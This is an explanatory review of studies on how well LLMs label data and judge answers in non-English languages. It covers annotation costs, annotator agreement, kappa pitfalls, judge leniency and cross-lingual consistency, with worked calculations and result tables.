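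Fine-tuning makes more sense for very large collections. Nasuto and colleagues estimate that labeling 10 billion tweets would cost $2,900 with their model and $316,000 with the cheapest commercial model they considered. The $2,900 covers only electricity, because the university already owned the hardware. They compared their model with the commercial ones on speed and cost, but not on accuracy.

### Finding and paying annotators

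Researchers need people to check a model in any language, and suitable people can be hard to find. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) wanted to cover 30 languages. The task was to mark false or unsupported statements in answers to factual questions. They recruited annotators for only five languages (Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish), citing cost.

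For each of the five languages, five people labelled 100 passages each. They needed a degree and a good command of English, since the instructions and reference articles were in English. The pay was $14 an hour, but most people who passed the screening test left because the work was so demanding. The human labels cost $4,581 in total, or about $916 per language, while GPT-4 wrote and labelled the test passages for about $77 per language. At $916 per language, human labels for the other 25 languages would have cost roughly $23,000, if the researchers could have found the annotators.

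Testing a system against GPT-4's labels instead of human ones can make it look much better than it is. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues trained a program to detect false statements and scored it against both GPT-4's labels and human labels. In German, its F1 was 0.90 against GPT-4's labels and 0.65 against the human ones. In Arabic, the scores were 0.83 and 0.62. GPT-4 had also produced the errors in the training data, so the program had learned to find the kind of errors that GPT-4 inserts.

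The study also found that annotators agreed more with GPT-4 than with one another. This is weaker evidence for GPT-4 than it seems, because two steps in the study favoured people who judged as GPT-4 did. To join, annotators had to reach 40% agreement with GPT-4's labels on ten test passages. Then, for the passages that all five people had labelled, the researchers kept the labels of whoever agreed with GPT-4 most.

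The problem is worse for languages with less text. The researchers wanted to cover more language families, but GPT-4 and Gemini wrote too poorly in languages such as Amharic, Hausa and Tamil to produce test passages. As a result, the study has no human or model labels for these languages.

Readers often cannot tell how well qualified the annotators were. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) examined 2,667 human annotation tasks in papers published at leading computational linguistics venues between 2018 and 2025. Researchers described how they recruited annotators for 90% of the tasks, but reported the annotators' language proficiency for only 24% and their training for 19%. The audit did not record the language of the texts, so it cannot show whether reporting is worse outside English. The annotators may still have been qualified, but without these details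 readers cannot judge whether a model's agreement with them is good evidence that its labels are correct.

To collect these details, Kunilovskaya and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model, after comparing it with human coders on 41 papers. The model's agreement with the final human labels had an alpha of 0.61, compared with 0.59 between the coders. This is a good result on a complicated codebook, but the texts were academic papers, which have little of the slang and sarcasm found in the Marathi tweets.

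### When annotators disagree

Poor agreement among annotators limits how well any model can score, even a perfect one. Suppose a question has two equally common answers, and each annotator independently gives the right one with probability *p*. Two annotators agree if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability p² + (1 − p)². Chance agreement is 0.5, so the formula for kappa simplifies to:

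kappa = (2p − 1)²

In the Slovak study, agreement on the stance towards migrants was 0.18, which corresponds to annotators who are right 71% of the time. A model that was always right would match the majority of three such annotators on only 80% of the articles. GPT-4 matched the majority on 70%. A model with that score would be right about 83% of the time if its errors were unrelated to the annotators' errors, which would make it more reliable than any single annotator even though the score looks mediocre.

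These numbers are only an illustration, because the Slovak question had four possible answers and they were not equally common. The error can also be in the opposite direction. A model that has the same prejudices as the annotators, or copies them from labelled examples in its prompt, would match the majority label more often but be right less often. Accuracy against the majority label cannot distinguish these cases.

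The problem is much smaller when annotators agree more. A kappa of 0.63, as in the Russian study, corresponds to annotators who are right about 90% of the time, and a perfect model would match the majority vote of three such annotators on 97% of the posts. GPT-4's errors in that study were concentrated on the posts the annotators disagreed about. Its accuracy was 84% to 86% on posts where they agreed and, in three of the four set-ups, 62% to 68% on posts where they disagreed. The fourth set-up has identical scores for both groups, probably because of a copying error, since its overall accuracy implies about 68% on the disputed posts.

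Human agreement on all three Slovak stance questions is below 0.2, the minimum that Omar and colleagues recommend for their replacement test. The low agreement might come from the articles, a vague codebook, or the difficulty of training 100 people to apply it consistently. Clearer instructions might raise it considerably, as they did for the three coders in Nakamura and colleagues' study. Until the Slovak annotators agree more often, testing a 2026 model on these questions would reveal little about whether it could replace them.

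## How well judges agree with human raters in other languages

Researchers test a judge much as they test a labeller. Native speakers rate a set of answers written by models, the judge rates the same answers, and the researchers measure how closely the two agree in each language. Human raters may disagree with each other more in one language than in another, so researchers also need to compare the judge's agreement with the raters to the raters' agreement with each other.

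Outside English, there is better evidence for trusting a judge's choice between two answers than for trusting the score it gives a single answer. Scoring requires the judge to apply the same standard for what deserves a 3 or a 5 every time and in every language, while choosing only requires it to tell which of two answers is better.

### GPT-4's scores in nine languages

In *Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?*, Hada, Gumma and colleagues (2023) ran an early comparison of GPT-4's scores with human ratings. An application built on GPT-4 wrote documents, continued passages and summarised texts. Three people rated each of the 7,373 outputs, scoring how natural the text sounded, how good the content was and how well it followed the instructions, each from 0 to 2. They also marked offensive content and made-up facts. GPT-4 then rated the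 same outputs, so it was judging its own writing.

The table compares the three people with one another, and GPT-4 with their majority rating. F1 is weighted by how often each score occurs.

| Language | F1, people | F1, GPT-4 | Kappa, people | Kappa, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| German | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| French | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
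| Italian | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Portuguese | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.09 |
| Spanish | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Chinese | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| Czech | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| Japanese | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.02 |

GPT-4's F1 scores were about as high as a person's in English and German but much lower in Japanese. Its kappas were much worse because most outputs were good. If people give 90 of 100 outputs the top score, a judge that gives every output the top score without reading it agrees with them on 90, but its kappa is zero. GPT-4's kappas in Chinese and Japanese were about what such a judge would get. Even in English, its kappa was far below the human one, so its F1 of 0.97 was probably high largely because few English outputs had faults.

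Hada and colleagues caution against relying on kappa here, but acknowledge that they cannot tell how much of the raw agreement came from GPT-4's tendency to give high scores. The scores suggest that this tendency mattered. GPT-4 usually gave a 2 even when human raters disagreed or gave lower scores. In Portuguese and Chinese, it almost never gave a 0 or a 1 to outputs the raters disagreed about. More detailed instructions may have reduced the bias slightly, but they also lowered agreement a little.

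In another test, the researchers shuffled 10% of the words in each text and checked whether GPT-4 lowered its score for naturalness. For documents written from a prompt, the Chinese and Japanese scores did not fall. Hada and colleagues suggest that word order may be flexible in these languages, but this is doubtful for Chinese, whose grammar depends heavily on word order. The shuffling may also have changed very little. Neither language puts spaces between words, so a program that splits text at spaces would have found few words to move.

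*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* cites the study as evidence that the bias is worst in lower-resource languages and those not written in Latin script. But none of the nine languages is low-resource by that survey's own definition. Six are in the top class of Joshi and colleagues' scale, and Italian, Portuguese and Czech are in the class below. The study did not test Yoruba, where it is reasonable to expect worse results.

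### Choosing and scoring in ten Indian languages

*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) tested both formats. Native speakers wrote 20 questions in each of ten Indian languages: five about health, five about finance and ten about local culture, such as why a woman's parents pay for the birth of her first child in Telugu tradition. Between 12 and 20 models answered in each language. GPT-4 and three native speakers compared 21,690 pairs of answers and scored 2,880 single answers for language, quality and made-up facts. The table gives the average kappas.

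| Questions | Choosing: people | Choosing: people and GPT-4 | Scoring: people | Scoring: people and GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Health and finance | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Cultural | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

When choosing between answers, GPT-4 agreed with people almost as well as they agreed with each other, and in Hindi and Kannada it did at least as well as a person. When scoring answers, GPT-4 agreed with people much less than they agreed with each other, and its agreement was lowest in Bengali and Odia. The annotators also found scoring harder, partly because they had to search online to check for made-up facts, but their agreement with each other fell only from 0.54 to 0.49.

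Cultural questions lowered GPT-4's agreement with human raters both in choosing and in scoring, but probably for different reasons. In choosing, people also agreed with each other less on these questions, so part of GPT-4's drop may come from the questions being harder to judge. In scoring, people's agreement with each other was only 0.02 lower on cultural questions, while GPT-4's agreement with them was 0.13 lower. The scoring result is fairly direct evidence that a judge can lack the cultural knowledge that native speakers use.

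The choices may have been easier than those most researchers face, because some of the models produced gibberish in these languages. Zheng and colleagues found that judges agree with people more often when one model is much better than the other, so GPT-4 would probably have agreed with people less often if all the models had been good.

Watts and colleagues also compared the model rankings produced by human and GPT-4 ratings. The average Kendall correlation was 0.76 for choices and 0.65 for scores. In Bengali, the correlation for scores was only 0.43, which means that GPT-4 put about 30 of the 105 possible pairs of 15 models in the opposite order from people. In Telugu, also with 15 models, the correlation was 0.91, and only about five pairs were reversed.

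A judge can rank systems well despite making many individual mistakes. In Marathi, GPT-4 often disagreed with people about which of two answers was better, but the correlation between its ranking of the systems and theirs was 0.82. Over 1,452 comparisons, errors in different directions largely cancel out. A consistent bias still affects the ranking, and GPT-4 ranked itself 1.4 places higher on average than people did.

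GPT-4 also tended to avoid ties. When people found made-up facts in both answers, GPT-4 still picked a winner 87% of the time, compared with 53% for people. The study did not include English, so it cannot show how much of this is specific to Indian languages.

### What inflated scores hide

GPT-4 gave higher scores than people in both studies. This matters most when researchers use the scores to compare languages. Suppose native speakers would give the answers from a company's chatbot an average of 4.2 out of 5 in English and 3.7 in Bengali. A judge scores the English answers correctly but adds half a point to every Bengali one. Both averages are then 4.2, and the company wrongly concludes that its Bengali users get equally good answers.

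A correlation would not reveal the problem, because it stays the same if the judge raises every Bengali score by the same amount. Inflation can also distort rankings within a language, because an answer that already deserves the maximum score of 5 cannot score higher. Suppose chatbot A earns a 5 on 80 of 100 answers and a 4 on the rest, while chatbot B earns a 5 on 40 and a 4 on the rest. Their averages are 4.8 and 4.4. If the judge raises every 4 to a 5, both chatbots average 5.

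Having the judge choose between two answers avoids this problem, since a bonus given to both cancels out. But it cannot show a quality gap between languages either, because one Bengali answer can win even if both are bad. A chatbot that beats its rival 60% of the time in both English and Bengali may be excellent in one language and barely usable in the other.

Researchers can check a judge directly by having native speakers score some of the same answers in each language and comparing the average scores. If the difference between the judge's score and the speakers' score has a standard deviation of one point across answers, 100 answers are enough to estimate how much the judge overscores on average to within about 0.2 points. With 20 answers, the margin is about 0.4 points, just small enough to detect overscoring of half a point.

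There is good evidence that GPT-4 was lenient, but less evidence that it was more lenient in languages it handled less well. Chang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Multilingual NLG Evaluation Abilities of LLM-Based Evaluators*, provide some indirect support for the second claim. They damaged titles and summaries in seven languages, for example by reversing a statement's meaning, and had ten models score the texts before and after. Most of the models lowered their scores more in English than in any other language. A judge that misses such errors in Telugu will score bad Telugu answers higher than equally bad English ones.

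### Health advice and safety labels

*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) found very weak agreement between human raters and a newer judge, GPT-4o. In the Samiksha project, native speakers of Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam wrote 810 health questions, including whether papaya leaves help against dengue, and three models answered them. Native speakers then rated each answer "yes", "somewhat" or "no" for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. GPT-4o rated the same answers, as did Sarvam-M, an Indian model that had written a third of them.

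Both judges gave nearly every answer close to the top score, while human raters' scores varied about four times as much relative to their average. The judges' scores correlated with the human scores at about 0.13 and with each other at 0.40.

A correlation of 0.13 is very low, but it is hard to interpret. The main analysis does not report how well the human raters agreed with each other. The raters were not medical experts and found accuracy hard to assess, so a judge could disagree with them about accuracy and be right. The width of the confidence intervals also fits a sample of 810, one item for each question, so Hamna and colleagues seem to have averaged the scores of the three models' answers before calculating the correlations. If so, the result shows that raters and judges disagreed about which questions the models had answered well, but not how often they disagreed about which answer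 was best.

By average score, people and both judges ranked Qwen3 first, Sarvam-M second and Llama 3.1 last. When choosing between two answers, people still preferred Qwen3, strongly so in Hindi and Kannada, but GPT-4o preferred Sarvam-M in all three languages. Sarvam-M, the other judge, preferred Qwen3, so it did not simply favour its own answers. In *PARIKSHA*, choices had usually given more reliable rankings than scores. Here scores were more reliable, although with three models the only difference is the order of one pair.

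Uppadhyay and colleagues cite all three studies when they warn that judges often agree poorly with human raters in languages other than English. Sunayana Sitaram worked on all three studies and on the paper that cites them. The studies are separate tests with different raters, but replications by unconnected teams would strengthen the case.

Judges have done better on simpler questions. *IndicSafe* (2026) compared GPT-4o's safety labels with human ones on a 5% sample and found a kappa of 0.69 in Hindi, 0.67 in Bengali and 0.65 in Marathi. Agreement varied more by type of prompt than by language, from 0.56 on tricky or ambiguous prompts to 0.71 on requests for harmful instructions.

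*Script Gap* (2025) tested whether a judge could tell if a medical model had understood patients' messages in six South Asian languages written in Latin letters. The judge agreed with people on 75% of the Nepali messages and 95% of the Hindi ones. With only 20 messages per language, the difference is four messages, too few to show that the judge was worse in Nepali.

*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (October 2026) used a current judge, Gemma 4 31B, to decide whether models had refused a request. A native speaker of each of five Indian languages reviewed 320 of its labels in that language. Agreement was almost perfect in four languages, but the Telugu reviewer rejected 68 labels, or 21%. In all 68 cases, the judge had labeled an answer a refusal and the reviewer thought the model had complied. Four of the 16 prompts accounted for 46 of these disagreements, and the reviewer accepted 91%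 of the labels on the other 12.

The researchers also had a second model, GPT-6 Luna, label some of the answers. Its agreement with Gemma was as high in the Indian languages as in English, so this comparison did not reveal the problem in Telugu. The only Telugu reviewer may have been wrong about those four prompts, but a second model cannot replace a native speaker as a check. The reviewers saw the judge's label before deciding whether it was correct, which probably raised agreement. Refusals are also easier to recognise than good answers, so Gemma's success in the other four languages is only weak evidence that it could score answer quality.

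### Agreement and the amount of text in a language

If judges struggle because they have seen too little text in a language, they should agree less with the correct scores in languages where they have seen less text. Chang and colleagues tested this by having ten models score the same 500 answers in seven languages. The answers came from RECON, a test set that Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues built for *Cross-Lingual Auto Evaluation for Assessing Multilingual LLMs* (2024). GPT-4o wrote each answer to deserve a particular score from 1 to 5, and the researchers checked that it did. GPT-4o then translated the answers and people corrected the translations, so each answer has the same correct score in every language.

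The table shows the correlation between the correct scores and those given by five of the judges.

| Judge | English | German | Hindi | Urdu | Bengali | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
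| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

All five judges did worse on average in the four South Asian languages than in English and German. The gap was small for the two best judges and large for the two Llama models. This suggests that language matters less as judges improve.

The correct scores are the ones GPT-4o wrote the answers to match, although Chang and colleagues describe them as human judgments. Doddapaneni and colleagues also ran a test in which three trained native speakers scored three models' answers to 100 RECON questions in each of four languages. The next table compares the two kinds of test for GPT-4o and for Hercule, a judge that Doddapaneni and colleagues trained. The first two rows are kappas that give partial credit for near misses, and the next two are correlations.

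| Comparison | Bengali | Hindi | Telugu | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with preset scores | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Hercule with preset scores | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o with native speakers | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Hercule with native speakers | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Native speakers with each other | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.46 |

Kappas and correlations can't be compared in size, but the order in which they rank the languages can. GPT-4o did equally well in Bengali and Hindi on the preset scores, but it agreed with native speakers far less in Bengali than in Hindi. Telugu was its weakest language on the preset scores but not with native speakers. A test with preset scores can therefore fail to show that a judge disagrees with native speakers in a particular language.

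Disagreement among the Bengali speakers does not explain the low figure, because the Hindi speakers disagreed just as much. If the 0.38 is the typical correlation between two speakers, a standard formula gives the reliability of three speakers' average:

reliability = 3 × 0.38 / (1 + 2 × 0.38) = 0.65

Even a perfect judge would have a correlation of only about 0.8 (the square root of 0.65) with that average. GPT-4o's correlation is 0.37, less than half of this. The sample is small, but *PARIKSHA*, which used different questions and raters, also found poor agreement on scores in Bengali.

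Tests in which the judge picks the better of two answers, where guessing scores 50%, show a smaller effect of language. *M-Prometheus* (Pombal, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o was right on 86.0% of pairs in RewardBench, an English test, and on 85.8% in its translations into 23 languages. But GPT-4o scored only 71.9% on *MM-Eval* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2024), a mostly untranslated test that covers 18 languages, including Swahili, Basque and Galician. Some of its questions are unusual, such as those about words that sound alike, so the lower score does not prove that GPT-4o judges ordinary answers worse in these languages.

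### Judges trained for many languages

Researchers have also tried to improve judges by training them on graded answers in several languages. To train Hercule, Doddapaneni and colleagues started with 100,000 English examples that GPT-4 had generated. Each contains a question, an answer, a scoring guide, a reference answer, an explanation and a score. They used GPT-4o to translate the questions and answers into six languages and left everything else in English. They then trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B for each language to write an explanation and give a score.

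On the preset scores, Hercule's average kappa over the six languages was 0.73, compared with 0.64 for GPT-4o. This is impressive for such a small model, but the test resembles Hercule's training, since in both cases a model wrote answers to match a score. Hercule's lead was smaller on agreement with native speakers, with an average correlation of 0.62 compared with 0.57 for GPT-4o. Hercule was better in Bengali, Telugu and Urdu, while GPT-4o was better in Hindi. No native speakers rated answers for this comparison in French or German, the other two languages.

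A judge may not need training in every language it evaluates. A copy of Llama trained only on the English examples had a kappa of 0.08 in Hindi, but one trained on the German examples reached 0.70. Since German examples teach a model nothing about Hindi, the German copy had probably learned a more general skill, how to compare an answer in another language with an English reference. This is encouraging for languages with no training examples, although the 0.70 comes from the preset scores.

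Because of how the model splits words into tokens, about 20% of the Telugu examples and 5% of the Bengali ones exceeded the 4,096-token limit on Hercule's training texts. This may be why its kappa was lowest in Telugu. Current models accept much longer texts, so the problem should now be rare.

Reference answers helped Hercule but not most of the untrained judges. Without them, Hercule's kappa in Bengali fell from 0.74 to 0.66. On the same test set, Chang and colleagues found that adding a reference answer lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's correlation in all seven languages, by 0.25 in Telugu. Hercule was trained to use reference answers and gave explanations with its scores, while Chang and colleagues told their judges to reply with only a number. An untrained judge is therefore worth testing both with and without a reference answer.

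Pombal and colleagues trained the M-Prometheus judges, which have between 3 and 14 billion parameters and can score answers or choose between them. They added examples in French, Portuguese, Greek, Chinese and Hindi to an existing English set. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the questions directly in each language, with five answers of different quality for each question. The quality level it was asked to produce served as the answer's correct score. They also added 80,000 graded translations made the same way.

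Training examples written directly in a language worked better than translated ones on every test except the translated version of RewardBench. Training on translations seems to help most when the test is also a translation. This may have helped Hercule on RECON, since it was trained on translated examples. On *MM-Eval*, Hercule was right only 49% of the time, no better than guessing, though it was trained only to score answers, not to choose between them.

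The table compares the largest M-Prometheus judge with GPT-4o and with Qwen2.5 14B, the model it was built from.

| Judge | MM-Eval | RewardBench, 23 languages | RewardBench, English | Correlation with human rankings of translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.9% | 85.8% | 86.0% | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 68.2% | 80.8% | 82.4% | 0.31 |
| M-Prometheus 14B | 77.3% | 79.5% | 79.7% | 0.48 |

Training made the model much better on *MM-Eval* and at judging translations, but slightly worse on both versions of RewardBench. The trained model was particularly good at detecting answers that mixed languages. The base model was better at judging chat, which is what many researchers would want a judge for.

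Only the last column of the table uses human ratings; the other tests have fixed correct answers. The ratings came from students, who scored translations of book excerpts between English, German and Chinese, three languages with plenty of text. Pombal and colleagues also had the judges pick the best of 30 answers from a small model in French, Chinese and Hindi. The answers M-Prometheus 14B picked beat the small model's usual answers 64% of the time, but another language model decided which answers won.

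Hercule and M-Prometheus both build on models from 2024, and a current general model may well do better without special training, as GPT-4o already did in Hindi. M-Prometheus still has the practical advantage that anyone can download it and keep using the same version, so a team that pays native speakers to check it once does not have to repeat the check when a company updates its model.

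## Whether a judge gives the same verdict on the same content in different languages

A research team that cannot find native speakers can still test a judge by giving it the same question and answer in several languages and counting how often the verdict changes. If the translation is faithful and the judge accepts an answer in English but rejects it in Telugu, one of the verdicts must be wrong.

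If a judge's yes/no verdicts on the same content in two languages differ on 20% of items, its error rates in the two languages add up to at least 20%. The total can be much higher, because the judge may also make the same mistake in both. A judge that is right on 70% of items in each language could give matching verdicts on anywhere from 40% to 100% of them. A consistency test can therefore reveal an unreliable judge, but a judge that passes may still be unreliable.

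### Five judges and 25 languages

In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and Aya Expanse 32B, a model built for many languages. The items came from five parallel datasets covering 25 languages in total. The judge marked each answer correct or incorrect in one set-up and graded it from 1 to 5 in another. The instructions were always in English.

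Fu and Liu treated each language as a separate rater and calculated Fleiss' kappa across the languages. The table gives the average over the five judges.

| Dataset | What the judge assessed | Items | Languages | Kappa, yes/no | Kappa, grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XQuAD | Answers about a passage | 1,191 | 11 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| MGSM | Solutions to school mathematics problems | 250 | 11 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
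| WMT23 | Translations from English | 196 | 8, counting English | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| XDailyDialog | The next line of a conversation | 996 | 4 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| WikiLingua | Summaries | 142 | 18 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

The paper's abstract gives an average kappa of "approximately 0.3", and later studies repeat that number. The averages in the paper's results are lower, at 0.24 for yes/no verdicts and 0.17 for grades. Only GPT-4o's yes/no verdicts average more than 0.3.

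Fu and Liu conclude that language models are not yet reliable for evaluating multilingual outputs. That may have been true of these models, but kappa is poor evidence for it because of the answers they chose.

### Why kappa was low even when verdicts matched

Fu and Liu showed the judges only reference answers from the dataset, to keep the content identical across languages, since parallel sets of wrong answers are hard to find. The right verdict was therefore always "correct". A good judge gives that verdict nearly every time, and the kappa formula then attributes most of the matches to chance.

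Suppose a judge accepts 95% of correct answers, and its verdicts in two languages match on 94% of items. If all the answers are correct, chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, and

kappa = (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.37

If an equal number of wrong answers were added, and the judge rejected 95% of them and was just as consistent about them, it would label half of all the answers "correct". Chance agreement would then fall to 0.5 and kappa would rise to 0.88, even though the judge was no better than before.

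Running the formula backwards recovers the raw agreement behind Fu and Liu's figures. GPT-3.5 accepted 97.67% of the XQuAD answers and had a kappa of 0.14:

chance agreement = 0.9767² + 0.0233² = 0.954

raw agreement = 0.954 + 0.14 × (1 − 0.954) = 0.96

GPT-4o accepted 65.57% of the WikiLingua summaries and had a kappa of 0.54, the highest in the study. With chance agreement at 0.55, that kappa corresponds to a raw agreement of 0.79. GPT-4o therefore changed its verdict about five times as often as the other judge, even though its kappa was much higher. The table gives the same calculation for all the yes/no results.

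| Dataset | Aya | Llama | Qwen | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XQuAD | 96% | 69% | 92% | 96% | 91% |
| MGSM | 60% | 59% | 73% | 69% | 80% |
| WMT23 | 88% | 58% | 87% | 90% | 80% |
| XDailyDialog | 86% | 71% | 77% | 78% | 80% |
| WikiLingua | 88% | 63% | 72% | 59% | 79% |

When all the answers are correct, every rejection is a mistake, and kappa measures only whether the mistakes fall on the same items in each language. A judge that wrongly rejected two answers in a hundred, but different ones in each language, would get a kappa of about zero, while one that wrongly rejected the same third of the answers in every language would get a kappa of 1. GPT-4o's result on WikiLingua partly fits the second case, although some reference summaries may have been bad enough to deserve rejection.

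Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) met the same problem in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*. They also had judges score mostly reference answers, and they report that kappa fell towards zero despite substantial raw agreement.

Raw agreement, by contrast, can greatly overstate consistency when one label dominates, as *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) warns. The best solution is to include wrong answers in the test, which makes both measures informative.

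Some of Fu and Liu's findings still hold after the correction. Llama accepted only 64% of the correct mathematics solutions, so its labels were not very lopsided. Its verdicts in two languages matched 59% of the time, when chance would give 54%, so its verdict on a solution in one language was almost useless for predicting its verdict in another. No judge did better than 80% on mathematics. But on XQuAD, four of the five judges were fairly consistent, although the kappas don't show it.

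### Languages with less text

Fu and Liu also compared the verdicts in each language with those in English. On XQuAD, the kappas for Spanish and German were between 0.30 and 0.61. On MGSM, one judge's kappa for Telugu was 0.002. Fu and Liu conclude that judges are particularly inconsistent in low-resource languages.

There is little evidence on whether a judge gives the same verdict on the same content in different languages. Fu and Liu's study includes Swahili, Bengali and Telugu only in its mathematics dataset, so it doesn't show how consistent the judges were on other tasks in those languages. Fu and Liu also don't report what share of the Telugu solutions each judge accepted, so readers can't tell how often the verdicts differed.

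A newer study, *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (Liu, Fan and Fu, 2026), avoids both the lopsided labels and the old models. It paired each of 311 exam questions from Global MMLU, in 23 languages, with its correct answer and a wrong one. Each language therefore had the same 622 answers, half of them wrong. The judges were GPT-6.1, the open model Qwen3.8-27B, and Jev, a cheap model that outputs a probability for each possible verdict instead of writing text.

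| Judge | Fleiss' kappa | Same verdict as in English | Accuracy, English | Accuracy, Swahili | Accuracy, Yoruba | Cost per 1,000 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 0.95 | 97.8% | 97.3% | 95.2% | 93.1% | $0.82 |
| Jev | 0.81 | 93.4% | 93.6% | 83.1% | 74.9% | $0.03 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.63 | 85.7% | 89.9% | 76.2% | 68.8% | $0.16 |

The rise from roughly 0.2 to 0.95 overstates how much judges have improved, because the newer test has balanced labels. GPT-6.1's accuracy is more convincing evidence of improvement, since it was right 93% of the time even in Yoruba, its worst language.

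Results from the two cheaper judges confirm Fu and Liu's suspicion about low-resource languages. Jev's verdicts in Yoruba matched its English ones only 77.5% of the time. When the two verdicts differ, at least one is wrong, so the error rates in the two languages must add up to at least 22.5%. The actual rates were 6.4% in English and 25.1% in Yoruba. But the amount of text in a language doesn't reliably predict how consistent the verdicts will be. Albanian is in the same low-resource group, and Jev's verdicts there matched the English ones 96.8% of the time.

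The two judges also made different mistakes. In low-resource languages, Jev's errors were mostly accepting wrong answers it had rejected in English, while Qwen's were mostly rejecting right answers it had accepted in English. A company testing its chatbot in Yoruba would therefore get too high a score from Jev and too low a score from Qwen. Neither kappa nor raw agreement shows this difference, which matters when comparing languages.

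Checking an exam answer is close to answering the question, so this test measures knowledge as much as judgment. It is weak evidence that a judge would be equally consistent when rating tone or helpfulness.

### Choosing between answers and scoring them

Changing the language can also change which of two answers a judge prefers. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (Yin, 2026) used 419 pairs of answers in which one clearly follows the instructions better. GPT-4.1 Mini translated them into Chinese, and four small commercial judges chose between the answers in each language. Between 11.1% and 14.4% of the verdicts changed. Accuracy fell by 2.7 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Flash, the best judge, and by 6.0 for GPT-4.1 Mini, the worst.

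Much of this instability has little to do with language. When Yin swapped the order of the two answers in English, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict on 13.6% of the pairs and DeepSeek on 9.3%. Translating the pairs into Chinese changed only slightly more verdicts, 14.2% for Claude and 11.1% for DeepSeek. Answer order is less likely to explain the loss of accuracy, because each judge saw every pair in both orders. But the translation may have caused it by improving the worse answer or damaging the better one. Yin checked the translations only with automatic tests for missing text and changed numbers.

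When the judges compared an answer with its Chinese translation, they declared a tie 82% to 98% of the time and otherwise chose the Chinese version more often, so they did not simply favour English.

Judges' scores shift more systematically across languages than their choices do. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, had four open models from 2024 and 2025 score the same content in 23 languages on a scale from 1 to 5. The average score differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points between the most and least generously scored languages. Hindi and Hebrew were near the top, and Italian, French and Spanish near the bottom. Because the content was the same, this is direct evidence that judges are more lenient in languages they handle less well, whereas the earlier comparisons with human raters gave only indirect evidence.

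Zhou and colleagues also translated the judges' instructions into each language, so some of the shift may come from their wording. Wording cannot explain all of it, because the same pattern appeared in four reward models, which are trained to give an answer a numerical score and receive no instructions. For these models, the rank correlation between a language's score and its share of the web was −0.81. Two newer judges, GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3-32B, had gaps of 0.55 to 1.28 points.

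A test in which the judge picks the better of two answers would not show that the judge scores the same content differently across languages. On questions about safety, one reward model picked the better answer 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian. But when Zhou and colleagues set one pass mark for all languages, the model passed 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. Subtracting each language's average score closed 61% of such gaps on average. This correction only works when the content is the same in each language. If a company subtracted the average from its chatbot's Bengali scores, it would also remove any real difference in quality between Bengali and English.

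### Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian

In *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, Chung and Freienthal (2026) looked at rankings of models instead of individual verdicts. Six models wrote customer-support conversations in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian, three related languages with complex word endings. The settings, such as the industry and the customer's problem, came from the same lists in each language. GPT-5-mini then scored 100 conversations per model in each language. Chung and Freienthal reasoned that a stable judge should rank the six models in the same order in all three languages.

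The rankings for grammar, readability and fluency were similar across the three languages, with Kendall correlations of at least 0.70. For coherence, meaning whether the conversation makes sense as a whole, the correlations were near zero or negative. The paper concludes that a judge's assessment of coherence does not carry over between languages without calibration.

Their own average scores do not support this conclusion. The table gives the coherence scores, which run from 0 to 3.

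| Model that wrote the conversations | Estonian | Finnish | Hungarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.99 | 2.97 | 2.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.98 | 2.99 | 2.99 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.93 | 2.89 | 2.94 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2.72 | 2.81 | 2.79 |
| Command-R | 2.56 | 2.64 | 2.57 |
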